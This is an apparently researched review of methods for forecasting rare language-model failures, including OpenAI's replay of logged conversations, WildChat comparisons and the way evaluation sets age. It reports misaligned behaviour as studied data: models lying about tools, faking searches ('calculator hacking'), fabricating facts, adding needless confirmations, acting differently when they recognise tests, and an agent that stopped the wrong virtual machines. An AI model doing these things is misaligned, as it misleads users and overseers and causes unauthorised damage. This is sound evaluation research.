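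Angell and colleagues also show that testing a single response per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 responses to each request were randomly sampled, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

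Grading mistakes could account for part of these increases. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. Given the 17.9% figure for Olmo, the grader must have wrongly flagged fewer of its responses than that, but it may have wrongly flagged more of another model's.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimated probabilities. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated elicitation probability was about one in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. Two prompts that a clustering algorithm would group together can carry very different risks, so testing one prompt per cluster would reveal little about the rest.

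They then used 30% of the reworded prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%. If a share *F* of test prompts have an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. The forecasts were close to the true values, but this was an easy test because the 70% group was only 2.3 times as large as the 30% group, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

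Importance sampling could supply accurate elicitation probabilities for the straight-line forecast, which would no longer depend on a fixed sentence. But Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling requires the tested model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

### Searching for rare inputs

An earlier study, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), looked for rare inputs instead. It estimated how often a random input makes a small model produce one chosen token. The model always picked its most probable next token, so each input produced the chosen token either every time or never.

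They chose tokens that appeared for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and established the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method then got only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one case from random sampling. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling over inputs searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights each one by how likely it was under the original distribution.
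- Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculates how often they would reach the values that produce the token, without having to find an example.

Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton still see a case for the second approach, because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to calculate. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the outputs as random would still give that output's probability.

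The follow-up study *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that the search often turned up no examples of the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester of a real product would not know. The follow-up omitted this adjustment and found that the best method depended on how heavily each kind of error counted. A new form of activation extrapolation usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Wu and Hilton's version did better when underestimates counted for more, because it tended to overestimate.

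Both studies used models with one to four layers and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently at random, such as English words in no meaningful order. There is no reason to expect the accuracy figures to carry over to a commercial chatbot. The studies do show that, when the tester knows the input distribution exactly, a method can estimate how often a one-in-a-million input occurs from far fewer than a million inputs.

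Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to full-sized models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using only the text of the responses. They look for two expensive failures, extremely long responses and endless repetition. Their method, RareTrap, expresses one small probability as a product of larger ones.

Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort shows the steps. They first sent 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens. They then made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, keeping a change only if the new response also reached 492 tokens. This gave them a new set of 1,000, in which the longest tenth reached 1,022 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 2,243. In the final set, 23.3% of responses reached the target of 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability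 was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

The whole process took 3,700 prompts. A random sample of that size would have contained about one response of the target length.

Across ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 prompts. Four comparisons with plain random sampling gave consistent results, but the researchers make no claims about accuracy for much rarer events.

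The weak point is the source of the prompts. A generator turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary, and the strings need not make sense. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which strongly suggests that they don't resemble ordinary messages. The results also depend heavily on the choice of vocabulary. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of a response of 20,000 tokens or more was 54.5% with the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how common these failures are in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same generator, where the probability of a response of 20,000 tokens or more ranged from 0.03% to 100%.

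### Prompts that neither the sample nor the generator contains

| Study | Source of prompts | Measures rare outputs? | Reaches rare inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Machine-written variations on one request | Yes | Only if they continue the pattern in the sample |
| Angell and colleagues | A fixed list of requests and rewordings | Yes | Hardly |
| Wu and Hilton | Random tokens | No | Yes, within the generator's range |
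| Eshra and colleagues | Random strings from a generator | Not separately | Yes, within the generator's range |

The straight-line forecast is the only one of these methods meant to predict failures on prompts much rarer than any in the test, and it works only when common and rare prompts lie on the same smooth curve. That is plausible for 100,000 variations on one request. But real traffic mixes thousands of kinds of prompt, and knowing the risk on one kind may not help predict the risk on another.

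Suppose one prompt in 50,000 concerns a particular rare medicine and the model always gives a dangerous answer to it, while every other prompt is almost perfectly safe. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no prompts about the medicine. The ten highest scores then come from other subjects, and the forecast is the same as it would be for a model that answered those prompts safely. A deployment of 90,000 prompts would have an 83% chance of including at least one about the medicine. No formula can correct the forecast, because the test data would be identical for the safe model and the dangerous one.

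Importance sampling over outputs does not help either, because it starts from a prompt the tester already has. A generator can produce some prompts that nobody has logged, but not all of them.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some small probability. In principle this leaves no prompt out, but it creates two problems. First, it gives a failure rate for that artificial distribution, and the tester can convert this into a rate for real traffic only by knowing how likely each failing prompt is in real use. Second, the search needs near misses to guide it. RareTrap can work from long responses toward longer ones, but it would have no such guidance with a model that behaves normally until a prompt contains one exact phrase.

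A tester with logged prompts can at least treat the two risks separately. A straight-line forecast within each well-sampled topic covers unusual wordings of familiar requests. The Good–Turing estimate gives the share of traffic made up of kinds of prompt missing from the sample. If that share is 20%, the forecasts apply to at most the other 80%, and the tester has to find examples of the missing kinds before judging how the model handles them.

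## Replaying logged conversations through a new model

A developer that already runs a chatbot can get realistic test prompts for its next model from people's conversations with the current one. It can cut each conversation off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation, and Williams and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT's GPT-5 series. The developer doesn't have to guess which prompts will cause trouble, because the logged conversations contain prompts in roughly the proportions the new model is likely to see.

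### The five steps

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for a bread recipe, got one, asked for the quantities in grams, and then went on chatting for another six messages. The method would use this conversation as follows:

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent logs. For each one it keeps the *conversation prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and removes everything after it. Here the prefix might end with the request for grams.
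2. The candidate model, which the developer is thinking of releasing, writes the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The developer fixes a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and measures how often it occurs in the replies. That rate is the forecast.
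5. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

The fifth step makes the method unusual. A score of 97% on a set of harmful requests doesn't predict a rate that anyone could later compare with actual use.

The method replaces only one reply, so all the earlier replies in the prefix come from the older model, and the user never reacts to the new reply. If a new model flattered people a little in every message, the replay would contain single flattering replies but wouldn't show what effect fifty of them might have over a conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts.

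A replayed conversation stops before the user can react, which also removes a useful clue for the third step. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT was to blame. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. In one of them, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user ran the macro and complained.

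### What the study covered

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. The four releases allow three forecasts because each forecast is made from conversations with an earlier model.

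The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing search results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

The sample leaves out a lot of traffic:

- users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models
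- Temporary Chats
- OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex
- conversations with file attachments.

The forecasts therefore don't cover a customer-service bot that runs on the API or a user who uploads a contract. The check after release leaves out the same traffic, so even a perfect match would not be evidence that the forecasts hold there.

The check also cannot reveal a consistent grading error. If the grader wrongly flags five good replies in 100,000 before release, it will probably do the same afterwards. The forecast will then look accurate even if the model never misbehaves.

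### Predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall

Williams and colleagues first asked whether replay could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common. They compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses this set to make decisions about releases.

When the real rate of a content violation changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. For smaller changes, replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9 of 14.

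Replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts on large changes is less certain than the percentages suggest. Three of the five cases in which replay did better concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so that set predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. Replay forecast between 0.7 and 1.9 bad replies per 100,000 for extremism. If each simulation used about 200,000 conversations, those rates represent one to three bad replies, and one or two more could have reversed the predicted direction. Excluding extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

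Only four of the 13 changes behind the 92% concern GPT-5.4, although Williams and colleagues attribute the figure to their GPT-5.4 study in a forum announcement. GPT-5.4 is the only model for which they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They analysed the other changes in retrospect.

### Predicting how common a behaviour will be

Replay also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

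Those figures sound good, but a much cheaper forecast does nearly as well. It simply assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. These are some of the published rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Replay forecast | Previous model's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
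| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Replay came closer on the first four rows, and the previous model's rate came closer on the last three. Over all 20 categories, the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both methods. The correlation with GPT-5.4's real rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. Almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others.

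The main planned test used a score called the negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is *p*, and graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score means the forecast gave the real count a higher probability. Replay scored better than the previous rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test of whether replay was better gave *p* = 0.66, which is no evidence in its favour.

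This doesn't show that replay is worse either, since twenty categories from one release are too few to settle the question. Errors on common behaviours dominate the average, and replay's results on two of these behaviours nearly offset each other. Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it put fabricated facts at less than half their real rate. With fabricated facts excluded, replay would have had the better average.

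Williams and colleagues defend replay by pointing out that it did better than a forecast of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. But "no change" is bound to be a bad forecast for categories that changed a lot, and a developer doesn't know before release which ones those will be. The comparison does show that replay picked up a good part of the real change in most of the 11 categories.

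The researchers filed their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, and each correction made replay look worse.

The original forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not significantly outperform either the previous rates (*p* = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13). The final comparison with Challenging Prompts gives *p* = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

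### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different prompts, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. For example, a browser tool might respond differently in the simulation. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Since the model and the source of prompts were the same, any difference from the real rate, apart from chance, must come from the setting.

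| Rates compared | Error measured |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Setting |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 replaying its own | Prefixes |
| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Total |

Suppose a behaviour has a real rate of 30 per 100,000. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 15, because the unrealistic setting halves it. Replaying the older conversations gives 20, because the older prefixes raise that 15 by a third. The two errors partly cancel, and the forecast of 20 is too low by a factor of 1.5.

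In the study, the setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic setting, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users, and they report that they have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software but can't collect next month's prompts. Still, the older conversations were only a few months old and came from a similar product. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not hold up if a model's capabilities change suddenly. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This suggests drawing prefixes from the most recent weeks, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may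 explain some of the variation.

### Whether the model recognises a test

A set of prompts can match real traffic in topic, length and wording and still give a misleading failure rate if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model fakes its results in 2% of ordinary coding sessions but in only 0.1% of sessions it classifies as tests. If it recognised every test session, the measured failure rate would be 0.1%, and adding more prompts would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2%. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

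Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in three ways. They had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and classify each as real use or a test. Other software searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor it.

| Source of the transcripts | Share that GPT-5.2 called a test | Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
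|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

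On the first and third measures, replayed conversations were far closer to real ones than to any of the tests in the table. Reasoning that mentioned an alignment test was rare in both real and replayed conversations and far more common in the tests for scheming and cheating. The software and maths tests, which don't assess alignment, produced none. The rates were slightly lower for replayed conversations than for real ones, possibly because, as a reply under the Williams and colleagues announcement suggests, failing tools and other surprises make a model suspect a test, and this happens less in replays without simulated tools.

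These results don't prove that a model can't tell replay from real use. The classifier judged one transcript at a time, so it could label 5% of both replayed and real conversations as tests and still be able to pick out the replay if shown one of each. The experiment also had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, whereas a real forecast puts a new model's reply after an older model's replies, and the mismatch in style might reveal the replay. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* therefore overstates the results by saying that the model doesn't realise it is being tested.

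Test recognition probably doesn't explain why replay did better than Challenging Prompts, either. Those prompts also came from real conversations, and OpenAI says that its tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation. Challenging Prompts consists of cases where earlier models failed, and a new model's failure rate on those cases may be only weakly related to how often it fails elsewhere.

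### Using public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private logs, but they can replay WildChat, whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for judging whether a failure is common or rare, but much less useful for choosing between two similar models.

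Sheahan and Carroll describe a related analysis that also includes GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and covers 19 categories. Their figures differ from the paper's, so the two sets shouldn't be mixed:

| Average errors with WildChat | Williams and colleagues, three models | Sheahan and Carroll, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with errors from private conversations | 1.4 times as large | 1.86 times as large |
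| Misalignment categories, grader reads the chain of thought | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 3.6 |
| Misalignment categories, grader doesn't read it | Factor of 3.1 | Factor of 4.0 |

The last row matters to outside auditors, who usually can't see a commercial model's full chain of thought. Accuracy fell modestly on average, and in the paper the drop wasn't statistically significant. But the loss can be large for a particular behaviour. Without the reasoning, Sheahan and Carroll's error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader who can't see the reasoning has little evidence that the model was uncertain.

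Sheahan and Carroll also found much larger errors for six kinds of misbehaviour that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, are mostly very short, and include few such cases.

They estimate that the errors in these six categories are about 37 times those in the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 for misalignment, since these are six of the eight misalignment categories. Perhaps the 37 comes from raw ratios, which become very large when one of the two rates is close to zero. The finding that WildChat is a poor predictor of agent-related failures is more trustworthy than the exact multiple.

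With a public dataset, researchers can also compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97).

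This agreement is surprising, since everyday chat contains few of the dangerous situations that Petri creates. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Behaviour in ordinary conversations may indicate how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failings such as made-up facts.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They had real-use rates only for OpenAI's models, so the study doesn't show how well WildChat predicts failures in other companies' models.

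### Simulating tools for agents

Replay is harder for agents because their behaviour depends on more than the text of a conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one session. If a new model runs a command that the old one never tried, the log doesn't contain the result. Letting an untested model run commands on live systems to get the result could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

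Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model supply the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, choosing only sessions for which they had the complete code. The simulator could consult four things:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
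- a database of tool responses from other sessions
- read-only versions of network services.

A judge model then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to identify the real one. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, and OpenAI reports that the rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in real use, allowing for sampling error. The second check is more relevant to forecasting, because simulated endings can look realistic and still contain too many or too few failures.

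The simulator is likely to be least reliable when a new model does something its predecessor never did, which is also what a developer most wants to find before release. The original session is little help in those cases, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and the simulator has to rely more on its other sources or invent a response. OpenAI's employees probably also use Codex differently from its customers, so the rates may not apply to customers.

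### Failures too rare for replay

Replay can find only failures that the sampled conversations bring out. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. OpenAI estimates that its experiments couldn't measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 12,500 times daily.

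Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions oversample risky conversations and correct for this with weights, which could extend the range. But this wouldn't help with a failure that depends on a new ability if the old conversations never require that ability.

The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour can also miss rare ones. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new type. They assumed that the search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were at most ten new types at or above that rate, the chance that any of them occurred too few times in the sample to be noticed would be at most 5%.

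The weak point is the assumption that the search never misses a behaviour with ten cases. The evidence for its sensitivity is a single retrospective success: the search would have found calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that model. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking, and according to OpenAI no other misaligned behaviour in the study was as common as it was in GPT-5.1. A search that finds the most frequent problem could easily miss one that appears ten times in 700,000 conversations.

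### Use since June 2026

OpenAI developed the method, supplied the data and graders, and tested the forecasts on its own models. It published the individual rates, so outsiders can redo the comparison with the previous model's rates, and the result is unfavorable to the method. But outsiders can't verify the rates themselves because the conversations are private.

OpenAI now uses replay in its *system cards*, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it used conversations with GPT-5.5 to forecast that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for the number of categories. With about 20 categories, as many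 as two could pass this test by luck.

To test the simulation, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the latter errors were too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI therefore compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, so that any bias they share cancels out.

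The sampling procedure may also have changed. In the system card, OpenAI describes sampling conversations uniformly and replacing the last reply, whereas Williams and colleagues describe sampling individual user messages. The two procedures can produce different rates from the same logs, as with OpenAI's usage statistics.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation so much since that model's release that it could no longer fairly compare the old forecasts with the real rates. It promises to prioritize such checks in future. Keeping a working copy of the old graders would help, since the forecasts and the later measurements have to use the same graders.

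For coding agents, replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real sessions, although it describes the absolute rates as low. In one session, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it picked three others and stopped the programs running on them. The simulated sessions were somewhat less convincing than before, passing for real 42% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

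OpenAI used replay again for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model's monitorability has fallen, meaning its behaviour is harder for a monitor to detect. If the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour than it missed of Sol's, the real improvement is smaller than the drop in flags.

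## How changes in use make an evaluation set out of date

An evaluation set drawn from logs contains prompts people sent in the weeks it covers. If people later send different prompts, the failure rate measured on that set can become wrong even though the model is the same. Whether the tester can repair the old set or needs new prompts depends on how use has changed.

### Three kinds of change

In the simplest case, the topics stay the same but their shares of the traffic change. On ChatGPT, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages in a year. Suppose people use a model only for coding and writing, and it fails on 10 in 100,000 coding requests and 1 in 100,000 writing requests. If coding is 10% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 per 100,000. If coding rises to 20%, the rate becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 per 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

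A tester can correct for this without new test prompts by labelling the topics in a sample of recent traffic and weighting the old set to match the new shares. Weighting makes the overall score somewhat less precise. For example, if a set has 100 prompts about coding and 900 about writing, and coding rises to 20% of traffic, each coding prompt gets a weight of 2 and each writing prompt a weight of 0.89. If scores vary equally in both topics, the weighted set is as informative as about 900 unweighted prompts. If coding rose to 50%, it would be as informative as only 360.

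The prompts within a topic can change too. People who used to ask for single functions might start asking for whole programs, and the failure rate on coding might double. The old coding prompts are all of the easier sort, so giving them more weight doesn't help. (If the tester had labelled functions and programs separately, and the old set had enough of both, this would just be another change in shares.)

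New kinds of use can also appear. Suppose requests to run commands on the user's computer come to make up 5% of traffic, and the model fails on 100 in 100,000 of them. Reweighting the old set can't account for these failures because the set contains no such prompts.

| Change | True failure rate per 100,000 | Estimate from the reweighted old set |
|---|---|---|
| Coding rises from 10% to 20% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
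| Coding rises to 20% and its failure rate doubles | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Coding rises to 20% of existing uses, and a new use takes 5% of all traffic | 7.7 | 2.8 |

In the last row, about two-thirds of all failures come from the new use.

### New users and old habits

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, examined how use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed between April and September 2024. They drew about 1,000 conversations from each day, and separately collected all the conversations of 11,905 users over the period. A language model classified the purpose of each conversation:

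| Purpose | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Writing or editing text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

The two purposes that shrank lost a total of 16.8 percentage points, so the total variation distance between April and September was at least 0.168. The average length of users' sentences grew by about half, which suggests that prompts were also changing within topics.

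Individual users changed much less. Between the first and last quarters of their active days, their sentences grew 6–10% longer, and they used Copilot for 10–30% fewer purposes and subjects. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that most of the overall trend came from new users with different habits. Their evidence is that, among people active on only one to four days, those who started later behaved more like the later traffic.

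The coding example could arise the same way. Suppose existing users devote 10% of their requests to coding and newcomers devote 40%. When newcomers send a third of all requests, coding makes up 20% of traffic, even if nobody's habits change.

Hicke and Tomlinson's sampling may have exaggerated the trend. To capture people's first conversations, they excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March. The early April sample therefore contained only new or returning users, while the September sample also included people who had stayed for months. Those regulars had used Copilot for more complex tasks from the start. The comparison by starting date only partly corrects for this, because a future regular who started in mid-September might have had only a few active days before the data ended. The finding that individuals changed little doesn't depend on this comparison.

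*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) also reports that users who joined later typically sent longer inputs, although the monthly distribution of input lengths stayed broadly stable. A stable distribution can therefore hide a change in who is using a system.

But new users aren't always the main cause. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's shift away from work came mostly from existing users. The two studies cover different products and aspects of use, so a tester can't assume that either pattern holds elsewhere.

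### How WildChat differs from Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson ran the same analysis on WildChat and found that its users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while questions about homes and cars made up 1.2% on WildChat and 4.9% on Copilot. Part of the gap may exist because Copilot is a search engine's assistant, which people presumably use to look things up.

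WildChat also contains many templated prompts. In the release with 3.2 million conversations, 39% share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. The most common template, which sets up a playful character for a gaming chat group, accounts for about 200,000 conversations. Programs probably sent many of the templated prompts, mostly in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left the later data out of their main analysis. A comparison of WildChat prompts from early 2024 and 2025 would largely measure the arrival of those programs.

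Nor is WildChat well suited to studying how individuals change. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) objects that it lacks people's full histories.

### What a "73% average loss" means

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) report that even moderate changes in prompts come with large performance drops, which they summarise as a "73% average loss". This figure is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost to a rival trained on better-matched prompts, not a 73% decline in the model's performance.

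The study began with 479,000 English prompts from WildChat and the answers OpenAI's models gave. It divided these by time, region and type of user (how early people started and how much they wrote). This gave 192 settings, each pairing training prompts from one part of the data with test prompts from another.

In one setting, a small model was trained on prompts and answers from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California. It was compared with an *oracle*, which started from the same base model but trained on other prompts from California. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer to each or declared a tie.

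The paper reports training 81 models, using three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 27 sets of prompts. The 27 sets contain about 225,000 prompts. The paper gives a total of 4.68 million training prompts, but this figure appears to count the same set again for each setting and base model.

The results differ sharply between the three divisions. MAUVE, the similarity score in this table, is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

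| Training and test prompts differ in | Settings | Similarity | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The first row is the most relevant to an aging evaluation set, and it shows a small effect. Excluding ties, the models trained on older prompts lost 54% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that age made no difference. They tended to lose more often as the time gap grew. However, the oracle trained on all the prompts up to the test period, including the older ones. The effect might have been larger if one model had trained only on old prompts and the other only on new ones.

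The losses for users and regions are hard to take at face value. Prompts from different types of user were more similar than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate across user types was twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average across time, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's. Seegmiller and Preum also don't report results for models trained on two random samples, which would show how often a model loses when the prompts haven't shifted.

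A few prolific users may explain part of the result. Both of the paper's examples from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sport, and both from Massachusetts ask for "vividly detailed" stories. If one person wrote many of a region's prompts, the oracle would have trained on that person's other requests, even though its training data excluded the exact test prompts.

An apparent change over time in what people want can also be the result of one template becoming popular. One of the paper's examples of a later prompt asks for image descriptions for Midjourney, an image generator. Hicke and Tomlinson counted about 146,000 conversations with a template of this kind in the larger WildChat release.

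The experiment tests old training data, not old evaluation sets. To learn how inaccurate a model's score on an old set is, a researcher would have to grade the same model on old and new prompts.

### Why OpenAI's replays show smaller errors

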